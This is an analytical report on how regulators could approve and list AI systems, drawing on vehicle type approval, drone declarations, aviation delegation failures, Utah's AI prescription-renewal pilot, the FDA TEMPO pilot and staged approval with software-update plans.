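According to the legislation tracker Parltrack, national accreditation bodies help assess the technical services, which work under the authority's responsibility. However, the European Parliament and Council allow a member state to designate its own authority as a technical service, so the regulator itself may be the "third party".

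An AI register would need an equivalent of the factory checks. Two hospitals can install identical copies of prescription software but choose different settings or connect it to different record systems. An inspector would have to visit some hospitals to confirm that they were using the software as the laboratory had tested it.

### European rules for driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set up a special EU procedure for driverless vehicles. The European Commission considered automated driving too complex to approve on tests alone, so the maker must also document why its system is safe. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, explains how officials check this.

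The authority spot-checks the maker's argument. Officials look at whether it is logical, whether the engineers built what it describes, and whether the maker's tests covered enough situations. The maker may keep its confidential hazard analysis on its own premises, as long as officials can inspect it there.

The technical service then performs or witnesses tests on points that the authority wants to check. Some tests take place on a track and others on public roads. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, road curvature and obstacle. Testers also simulate faults in individual components to see how the vehicle responds. Computer simulations can support an approval but can't be the only basis for it.

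These tests are short. The lane-keeping test, for instance, has to last at least five minutes, which is long enough to reveal a gross fault but not one that causes a crash every million miles. Evidence about rare crashes therefore has to come from the maker, and the reliability of the approval depends on how well officials can find gaps in that evidence.

The maker also needs a certificate for its safety management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and repairing its vehicles. The certificate lasts at most three years. If the authority finds major failings that the maker doesn't address immediately, it must withdraw the certificate, and the maker may then lose the vehicle's approval too. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) lists this certificate among its preconditions in *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*.

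Approval doesn't allow a driverless vehicle to run everywhere, because member states still regulate its use in traffic and local transport services. The EU has also capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* began to lift that cap in March 2026, starting with cars that park themselves.

### The UN's two sets of rules

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. They have the same technical requirements but belong to different treaties, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle security company.

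| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global technical regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Who checks | One country's approval authority, on behalf of the others | Whoever national law chooses, including the maker |
| Status | Could take effect at the end of January 2027 | Adopted, but each country has to write it into its own law |

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July, and it will be adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (Global Issues, 2026), a reprinted UN News story, gives a start date about a month after the June vote, but that doesn't match the treaty notice.

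The global technical regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. China is already writing mandatory national standards that build on it, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

Both texts rely more on the maker's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's delegate explained at a March meeting, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach is sensible for systems that nobody can test exhaustively, but two competent officials may reach different conclusions from the same file. The European Commission has since proposed harmonising safety-management audits in a second phase of the rules, according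 to GlobalAutoRegs.

Differences between authorities matter because countries will accept one another's approvals under Regulation 185. At a preparatory meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements would also apply to authorities in countries that merely receive an approval, according to minutes that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. The British delegate replied that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval. A country could therefore admit a driverless car without employing anyone able to judge it. This avoids duplicated work, but it also spreads any mistakes the granting authority makes.

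Tesla's driver-assistance system has already caused a dispute of this kind in the EU, although it needs an attentive driver and so wouldn't belong on an approval register. In April 2026 the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, warned that a single national approval could lead to hands-off driving in cities across Europe (*Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*). Sweden's transport authority later urged the EU to reject the software unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits, according to *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026).

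A register entry should therefore name the authority and the laboratory that checked the system. If one of them later proves careless, other countries can find every approval that depended on its work.

### American self-certification

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and attach a label to each car saying so. No federal official approves the design first. NHTSA later buys and tests some cars, investigates complaints and crashes, and can order a recall.

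Self-certification costs the government little and doesn't delay new car models. It works reasonably well for parts such as seat belts, because the standards specify how to test them and NHTSA can repeat the tests. But no federal standard specifies how well a car must drive itself. A driverless taxi with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can meet every federal standard even if no one outside the company has examined its driving software, although some states require their own permits.

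NHTSA can still act against defective software, but it will often learn of the defect from a crash. On 31 July 2026 it opened a consultation on updating its guidance for automated driving, with possible chapters on safety management and dealing with emergency services. The guidance is voluntary, and the comment period is due to close a year later, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

Self-certification can't support an approval register, because the regulator makes no decision that an entry could record. It could support a disclosure register.

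### How the FAA accepts a drone maker's declaration

A declaration still requires the regulator to make a decision. The FAA uses declarations for two of its four categories of small drones that may fly over people.

| Category | Main requirement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs no more than 0.55 lb (250 g), with no exposed blades that could cut skin | The pilot; no declaration needed |
| 2 | Would injure someone no more severely than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of energy | The maker declares and the FAA accepts |
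| 3 | The same test with a limit of 25 foot-pounds (34 joules), and tighter rules on where it may fly | The maker declares and the FAA accepts |
| 4 | Has an airworthiness certificate | The FAA |

For Category 2 or 3, a maker or a standards body first proposes a way to measure the injury a falling drone would cause. Once the FAA has accepted the method, the maker tests its model and files a declaration that names the model and the method. The maker must also declare that the drone has no exposed blades that could cut skin and no known safety defects. It must let the FAA inspect its premises and records and witness tests, and it needs a procedure for telling owners and the FAA about defects. The FAA can later rescind its acceptance.

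This works because the main requirement is physical. Another laboratory can repeat an impact test and should get nearly the same result. No comparable test yet exists for whether medical software escalates dangerous symptoms soon enough. Until one does, a regulator that accepts a company's declaration on that point relies on the company's opinion of its own product.

### The proposed Part 108 rule

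The FAA wants to use declarations much more widely, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. Its proposed rule, known as Part 108 and published on 7 August 2025, would replace case-by-case permissions for such flights with a standard process. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the final version was still under White House review, where it had been since 10 July. The final rule was legally due by 7 December and may differ from the proposal.

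The proposal separates the drone from the company that flies it. For the drone, the maker would need an "airworthiness acceptance":

1. A standards body writes technical standards and test methods for the FAA's requirements.
2. The FAA decides whether to accept them.
3. The maker tests its design and declares that it complies.
4. The FAA accepts or rejects the declaration. It doesn't issue the traditional type certificate, which involves a much longer examination of the design.

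This route would be open to drones weighing up to 1,320 lb (about 600 kg), which is heavier than some small aeroplanes. An error in the standard could therefore do far more damage than one in the rules for flights over people.

The company flying the drone would need a permit or a certificate. Permits are for smaller, lower-risk operations and involve a lighter review. A delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 active drones, each weighing no more than 55 lb with its load. A larger operation would need a certificate, which involves closer FAA oversight and a safety management system. The approved setting would therefore depend on the operator's authorisation as well as the drone's.

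Under the proposal, one "flight coordinator" could oversee several largely automated drone flights at once, and the company wouldn't need a traditional pilot for each drone. Whether these flights are unsupervised depends on whether coordinators watch the drones or only respond to alerts. Whoever runs a register would have to establish which they do before listing a drone, because the FAA's acceptance alone wouldn't settle it.

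The proposal also relies on other aircraft, because crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. Ryan reports that the FAA reopened public comments on this in January 2026, and that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance. A maker can test whether its drone detects a broadcast signal, but no declaration about the drone can show whether the pilot of an old aeroplane will see the drone and turn away.

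### Matching the check to the risk

European regulators vary the amount of checking with the danger of the flight. They leave the lowest-risk drone flights free of prior approval and treat the riskiest much like conventional aviation. For many of the flights in between, the operator completes a Specific Operations Risk Assessment, known as SORA. It works roughly like this:

1. The operator rates the risk to people on the ground, using the drone's size and speed and the number of people below.
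2. It rates the risk of hitting another aircraft.
3. It takes credit for precautions, such as a parachute, that lower these ratings.
4. It combines the ratings into one of six levels.
5. It meets a list of safety objectives, with stronger proof at higher levels.

SORA rates the strength of a precaution separately from the strength of its proof. For low assurance, the operator only has to declare that it has met the objective. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, such as test results, and high assurance requires confirmation by a competent third party. A national authority reviews the whole assessment before allowing the flights. At the fourth risk level, the EU's aviation safety agency normally verifies the drone's design, and the top two levels require a full type certificate.

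An authority can let a small drone survey empty farmland largely on the basis of the operator's own claims, but a heavy drone crossing a city needs outside checks. The operator has a reason to underestimate its own risk, so the authority has to confirm the risk level before relying on the rest of the assessment.

Medical regulators could do something similar with the FDA's proposed risk grid. For software that recommends a cream for a mild rash, the regulator might accept a declaration and inspect a sample of the records. Software that adjusts insulin doses would need tests by an independent laboratory. If software could order clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own, the regulator should choose the test cases and have its own clinicians review the failures. All of these products could appear on the same register, as long as each entry listed who had checked the evidence.

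### How type approval missed the diesel fraud

Volkswagen's cheating software got through type approval partly because officials weren't looking for it. Since 2007, EU law had banned devices that weaken emission controls outside the test, with narrow exceptions. A European Parliament committee of inquiry reported in 2017 that national authorities had failed to enforce the ban. They had relied on a standard laboratory test, even though the European Commission's research centre had found much higher emissions on the road.

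Makers could also choose which technical service to pay and which country's authority to approach, which made this worse. A strict service or authority risked losing business to a more lenient one, so neither had much reason to run an extra test that the law didn't specify.

The EU's 2018 reform dealt with some of these problems. The German car industry association VDA explains that the old procedure mainly tested prototypes before approval, whereas member states must now also regularly spot-check vehicles on the market. They must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations. The Commission can run its own tests and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

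Authorities also review one another, and the Commission publishes a summary of the conclusions. But according to Parltrack, an authority doesn't have to undergo this review if all the technical services it uses are accredited to international standards. Accreditation can show that a laboratory is competent, but not whether the authority questions it rigorously enough. Makers can also still choose which country they apply in.

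### How delegated certification failed on the 737 MAX

American aircraft need FAA approval before they carry passengers, but the agency lets some of the manufacturer's employees check compliance on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this programme, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the Federal Aviation Administration knew about this, but the committee found no evidence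 that they had told the agency.

An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. It also found signs that Boeing had unduly pressured its own employees who were doing the FAA's work. Congress has since tightened the rules on what aircraft makers must disclose and on interference with these employees.

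Delegation has advantages. Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than any government inspector could, and the FAA would have needed many more staff to replace them. But an agency that delegates most of the work can gradually lose the knowledge it needs to notice what is missing from the evidence. AI regulators would face the same danger, because the people who best understand a model usually work for its developer.

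### Choosing and paying the testers

An outside laboratory still has a conflict of interest if the maker chooses and pays it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also reduced their pollution.

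The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Rechecking a smoke measurement is also easier than rechecking a judgement about medical advice. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who hires them. A regulator could collect a testing fee from every applicant, choose the laboratory and have a second laboratory repeat a sample of the tests.

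### Staff, time and access

Each arrangement leaves the regulator with different costs.

| Arrangement | Regulator's staff | Wait before use | Access to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator tests | Enough to test every applicant | Long if applications queue | Full access for government staff |
| Third party tests | Enough to oversee laboratories and challenge their reports | Depends on how many laboratories there are | Full access for the laboratory, under a confidentiality agreement |
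| Maker declares compliance | Enough to judge test methods and inspect a sample | Short, once a method exists | A right to inspect, which the regulator has to use |
| Maker certifies itself | Investigators | None | Usually only after a suspected failure |

Even a narrow product takes a lot of work to test. If a doctor needs five minutes to judge each of the 3,000 prescription renewals required to show a serious-error rate below 0.1%, the test takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks for one person. Getting a second opinion on every case would double that. A regulator could do this for a few products a year, but it could not test a taxi by driving it 7.5 million miles. For vehicles, it has to examine the company's records, so it needs data specialists more than test drivers.

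Access is harder to arrange for an AI system than for a car, which a laboratory can buy. Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss faults. Testers can be more thorough if they can examine the model's internal workings, retrain it, or read the developer's documents and earlier test results. A company that builds prescription software on another firm's language model may not have that access itself. The regulator would then also need the supplier's cooperation, and should refuse approval if the supplier withholds anything the tests require.

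Nobody appears to have counted the people qualified to test AI systems for approval, but Europe's experience with medical devices suggests a shortage is likely. When the EU tightened its rules for these devices, it also made the organisations that assess them, known as notified bodies, qualify again. By October 2022, makers had filed about 8,100 applications under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. The EU then extended the deadline for many older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028. The device industry had decades of experience with this kind of assessment, far more than there is in AI testing.

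Existing qualifications may not fit the job either. The EU's driverless vehicle rules require auditors to know two engineering standards, one for faults in electronic systems and one for dangers that arise without a fault, such as a camera misreading a scene. Auditors must also be able to take account of cybersecurity, but the rules don't name machine learning as a separate skill.

A regulator short of testers could begin with uses in which other professionals can judge the results, as eye specialists did in the IDx-DR trial. It should open the register to a new use only when at least two laboratories can test systems for that use. If there were only one, the regulator couldn't have another laboratory repeat the tests and would find it hard to drop the first for carelessness.

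### Auditors who examine companies

Six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but those auditors won't approve systems. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have also agreed to set up internal safety teams, and all of these commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards are ready.

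The closest equivalent in type approval is the audit of a carmaker's safety management. A good report could show that a company investigates incidents and tests models before releasing them, but not that a particular version of its refund agent is safe to handle customers' money without monitoring. A regulator could require a satisfactory audit before a company applies to the register, as European authorities do with the safety management certificate, but it would still have to check the evidence for each system.

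## Approving in stages, from supervised trial to unsupervised use

Some of the evidence a regulator needs can't exist until people use the system. Nobody knows in advance which patients will choose to renew a prescription through a chatbot, or how many will forget to mention a new diagnosis. If the regulator gives the software a full listing before finding out, pharmacists and patients will assume it is already proven, but refusing to list it at all may mean nobody ever collects the evidence.

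A regulator can list a system provisionally if it decides that the system is safe enough for a limited number of people under stated checks. The published entry lapses unless later evidence justifies full approval. Utah has no such register, but its trial of AI prescription renewals has most of the parts that one would need.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division, and the renewal service opened in January 2026. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed despite the word "draft" in its title.

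Legally, the agreement is a form of enforcement discretion. The licensing division promises not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice while the company follows the terms, and the text states that the agreement is not an endorsement or approval. Doctronic can't mention the agreement in its advertising without written permission.

The list of about 190 drugs includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A renewal goes through these steps:

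1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the bottle or label.
2. The software looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database.
3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Doctors do progressively less checking over three phases.

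| Phase | Patients | When a doctor checks | Unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Before the renewal reaches the pharmacy | No |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Afterwards, in every case | Yes |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Afterwards, in 5–10% of cases each month | Yes |

Unsupervised use would begin in phase two, because a patient could collect and take the tablets before any doctor looked at the case. State officials call only phase three "semi-autonomous," so readers could easily think that doctors keep control until then.

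Other accounts give different numbers. Awesome Capital's *Utah Medical Board Wants AI Doctor Program 'Immediately Suspended'* (2026), a repost of a medical news story, says the state reviews the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so phase one would cover at least 2,250 prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check 10% of cases in phase two. If the state has changed the rules, patients need to know which version applies to them.

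### How a company moves to the next phase

The agreement is vague about what Doctronic must achieve to leave phase one. The company must measure how often the software approves requests, how often doctors agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but the agreement sets no threshold for any of these. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds only that Doctronic must first show "consistent safety".

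Utah set numerical thresholds for Legion Health, whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before Legion can move to monthly sampling.

With these marks, everyone can tell in advance what counts as failure, but some doubt remains about a system's true disagreement rate. Legion would pass the first mark with four disagreements in 250 requests, but the 95% upper bound on its true rate would be about 3.6%. With nine disagreements in the next 1,000, the bound would be about 1.6%.

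### The first five months

The state published results for Doctronic's first five months in May 2026.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 72% of requests |
| First doctor agreed | 91% of those recommendations |
| First or second doctor agreed | 97% of those recommendations |
| Software passed the case to a doctor | 28% of requests |
| Doctor agreed that the case needed one | 69% of the cases passed on |

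Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number, so the uncertainty depends on a guess about its size:

| Requests in the sample | Renewals recommended | 95% confidence interval for the 91% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 | 82% to 96% |
| 250 | 180 | 86% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 720 | 89% to 93% |

At any of these sizes, Doctronic would have missed Legion's 98% mark. That doesn't mean the software was dangerous, because most of the disagreement seems to have been about missing information. TechTarget reports that in the other 9% of cases the doctors wanted more information, such as lab results.

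The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so they had the same conflict of interest as auditors hired by the factory they inspect. A reviewer who sees the software's recommendation first may also lean toward agreeing with it. A better test would use outside doctors who decide each case before seeing the software's recommendation.

*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites the 97% figure and calls the results "very reasonable". But the second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had wanted more information, not the 91% that the first had accepted, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The two figures imply that the second doctor sided with the software in about two-thirds of the disputed cases.

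A better defence of the 91% is that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another, as Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board. If so, a human doctor would fail Legion's test too. Agreement with a single reviewer is therefore a poor pass mark, and the state would do better to count serious errors.

About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its software and doctors disagreed as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. The absence of incidents is weak evidence about the software on its own, because a doctor had approved every renewal and could stop the bad ones.

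### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. It said it had heard about the trial only after the service was running. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped benefiting from the treatment. The chair, Alan Smith, later gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

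The state refused the next day, mainly because a licensed doctor reviewed every renewal in phase one, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. Officials offered to review the data with the board and said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They also complained that the 11 of 14 members who signed the letter had agreed on it outside a public meeting. The board then ratified the letter unanimously in a public meeting on 21 May, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). It also voted for a joint meeting with the AI office, and the two have since set up a working group.

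The state's answer was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't address phase two, when the doctor's check would come too late to stop a bad renewal. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, had supported the board's call for suspension pending a review. The trial also had support, including from the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which described it as a measured step with meaningful safeguards.

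### Whether the software needs health records

A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected. It doesn't show that their kidneys are failing. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, officials considered three ways to deal with this:

- Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could obtain the patient's health record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment.
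- Option B would require Doctronic to recommend both, but a patient could decline and give a reason.
- Option C would leave the rules alone.

The officials chose option B because option A could exclude many of the people the service is supposed to help. By one estimate, about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The officials also pointed out that pharmacists and clinics already renew prescriptions with little information. Utah pharmacists can give some emergency refills from the dispensing record alone, and busy clinics often approve requests without looking closely at recent tests.

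The officials conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. They also accepted that past records matter most in chronic illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

Their other argument, that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most, is less convincing. The memorandum itself gives metformin and statins as drugs for which laboratory results are relevant, and both are on the list. It also proposes new safeguards for several others:

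| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeats | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding before each refill; require current laboratory results, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never renew a short course automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a doctor's visit at 60 days and then every quarter |
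| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days |

The State of Utah slides list changes to the trial, including the removal of one drug, clearer procedures for certain others and better use of health records. Option B is reasonable for an allergy tablet, but the state was right to make some tests and visits compulsory for drugs that can cause bleeding or kidney damage. A register entry should give these conditions for each drug, because "about 190 common medicines" would hide the differences.

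### Doctors were still reviewing every renewal

For at least the first seven months of its pilot, Utah did not let AI renew prescriptions without a doctor, contrary to a common claim. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) repeated that claim in July. The state had encouraged the mistake in January, when the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called Doctronic "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills".

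In practice, doctors reviewed every renewal before it went to the pharmacy. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in mid-July that they were still doing so, though Doctronic expected to fully automate refills soon. Fierce Healthcare found the trial still in phase one seven months after launch, which would be about August. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state's pilots also included products from Legion, Nolla and August AI. It is unclear whether Doctronic has entered phase two since the summer.

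The state has also begun an independent review of Doctronic's data, but no results appear to be public. The results should be available before phase two begins, because the existing figures come from the company's own doctors. An earlier outside test found ways to deliberately misuse the system, but the state concluded that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

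The FDA is trying something similar for digital health products in its Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot. It lets selected makers supply devices without the usual marketing permission while they collect data on patients. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency does this through enforcement discretion, and only for care under ACCESS, a new Medicare payment model. It expects to choose up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas, and expects them to apply for that permission later.

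The public table in the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) lists each device with its maker, clinical area, intended use and contraindications (conditions that make it unsuitable for a patient). The FDA warns above the table that it has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for those uses. Dexcom became the first participant in July 2026, and MedTech Dive has since reported three more.

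| Maker | Device | Clinician's part |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | A glucose programme that gives tailored guidance and helps screen for diabetes | Patients and their clinicians or carers can use the data |
| Cadence | A tool for managing high blood pressure | Reports of its selection give no details |
| Limbic | Unpacked, in which an AI voice agent delivers therapy for anxiety or depression by telephone | A clinician oversees the service |
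| SonderMind | An app for adults with anxiety or depression | Patients use it alongside therapy or medication |

All four should have a clinician involved, because TEMPO is only for devices that patients use as part of clinician-supervised treatment. But a clinician can supervise the treatment without supervising the device. For example, Limbic's AI conducts a session unsupervised if the clinician only reads a summary after the call, but not if the clinician listens live and can interrupt. The table has no column for how the clinician supervises the device.

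The contraindications are useful, but only if someone notices when one applies. SonderMind's app, for example, is unsuitable for people who are suicidal, and a patient may become suicidal weeks after starting to use it. An entry should therefore record who checks for such changes and how often.

### Less evidence before launch, more monitoring after it

For lower-risk products, TEMPO already allows less certainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, an approach the FDA raised in its August 2026 discussion paper.

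The case for approving in stages is partly statistical. Few companies could run a trial with the 30,000 error-free cases needed to rule out an error rate above one in 10,000, but a popular service might handle that many in months. Waiting also harms patients. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because people don't take their medicines as prescribed. Easier prescription renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop taking drugs because of cost or side effects.

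Critics reply that monitoring doesn't protect the patients whose injuries provide the data. Those patients may not know they are part of an experiment, and the FDA may agree not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review for TEMPO participants. Eric Bressman, who proposed licensing clinical AI the way doctors are licensed, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

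A company also has less reason to finish a study once its product is on sale. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on the condition that its maker complete a further trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Congress now allows the FDA to require such trials to be under way before it grants this kind of approval.

Germany keeps an official directory of health apps that doctors can prescribe. An app must meet safety and data protection rules before it can be listed. If its maker can't yet prove that it helps patients, the regulator can list it for a year, marked as provisional, and can extend that period once. Some apps have lost their listing because their makers couldn't show a benefit.

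AI regulators could follow the same principle by accepting more doubt about whether a system helps than about whether it injures people. They could also accept more doubt where harm is mild, quick to appear and reversible, as with an unnecessary allergy tablet but not a blood thinner given to someone with an ulcer.

### Rules for a staged register

The FDA's warning about TEMPO devices shows why every entry needs its own status label. Anyone who copies Dexcom's row into a spreadsheet will lose the warning, because it is above the table. Three labels would be enough:

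- **Supervised trial:** a person still approves each decision.
- **Provisional, unsupervised:** the system works alone within a cap, and the regulator is still collecting evidence.
- **Approved:** the system has met the full evidence threshold.

A system with a waiver like Utah's would get the second label only after the regulator found it safe enough for the number of people allowed to use it. Patients should see the label in plain words, such as "a doctor will check this renewal after your pharmacy receives it".

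The number of cases in the next stage should depend on how much the regulator already knows about the system's error rate. Suppose the regulator will accept an expected 12 serious errors in that stage if the true error rate is at the 95% upper bound. After *n* cases without a serious error, the bound is about 3/*n*, so the next stage can have 12 ÷ (3/*n*) cases, or 4*n*.

| Cases checked so far, with no serious errors | Upper bound on the error rate | Cap on the next stage |
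|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 5,000 |
| 6,250 | 0.048% | 25,000 |

The first row matches Utah's phase two, if each patient makes one request. An error slows the expansion but doesn't have to end the trial. With one serious error in 1,250 cases, the next cap would be about 3,200 instead of 5,000.

Utah's agreement sets no cap on the number of renewals in phase three, and doctors would check as few as 5% of them. Showing that the serious-error rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 checked cases without a serious error. Doctors would have to check another 1,750 to reach that number, and at a 5% rate the software would have handled 35,000 renewals by then. If its true rate were 0.2%, which is compatible with a clean record in the first two phases, those renewals would include about 70 serious errors, of which the doctors would probably see three or four. A regulator should therefore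 have every case checked until the software reaches 3,000 clean cases, or at least limit how many renewals go unchecked.

Caps also guard against gradual expansion. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, said that most of Doctronic's drugs are low risk but warned that one approved use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger presence than intended (Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*). The regulator also needs to limit the number of trials, because each one will need doctors to review its cases. Utah's officials have asked the medical board to help them evaluate about 40 new proposals.

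The regulator should publish the conditions for leaving each stage before the first patient enters it. Otherwise officials can look at a result such as 91% and then decide it was good enough. The conditions should include a result that stops the trial as well as one that expands it. Doctors whom the company doesn't employ should judge the serious errors. If the company changes how cautious the software is, the count should start again. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more drugs after doctors found it overcautious, but the 91% figure wouldn't apply to the tuned version.

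Finally, a provisional entry should expire on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it. Utah's agreement with Doctronic does this well, lasting 12 months and allowing the company to request only one extension, of up to a year. But the first term began when the parties signed in October 2025, more than two months before the service opened, so it was due to end in October 2026 with much of the evidence still missing. It would be better to start the term with the first patient. TEMPO's table has no end dates, although the FDA discusses with each maker when to apply for permission.

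The expiry of an entry must not leave patients without their medicine. The software should stop accepting new patients on the expiry date, and the company should have to pay for a doctor to take over existing prescriptions. Otherwise, the regulator will find it very hard to let the entry lapse when thousands of patients are about to run out of tablets.

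## Handling software updates

A regulator approves the version of a system that it tested, but the company may release a new one every week. If every release needed approval and each decision took 90 days, the company would have released a dozen newer versions before the regulator approved the first. A safety fix for taxis that brake too late would wait in the same queue as a minor change, such as a new dashboard voice. But if no release needed approval, the register entry would soon describe a version that was no longer in use.

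No weekly release could build up its own safety record, because even a fleet of 100 taxis needs about four months to drive enough miles for a test based on injury crashes. The regulator therefore has to let most of the evidence carry over from one version to the next, and decide which changes make the old evidence unreliable. The size of a change is a poor guide to this, because a company could rewrite the whole seat heater program without affecting safety, while changing one number in the braking software could cause a crash.

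### The FDA's pre-agreed change plan

A pre-agreed change plan is a list of future changes, with tests for each, that the regulator approves in advance. The FDA calls it a predetermined change control plan. Covington dates the first ones to 2020, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), explains what a plan should contain.

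A company submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

1. **Description of changes.** The company lists the specific changes it intends to make and the performance that each must reach. "Retrain the model on images from newer scanners, with sensitivity of at least 85%" is specific enough to test, but "improve the model" is not.
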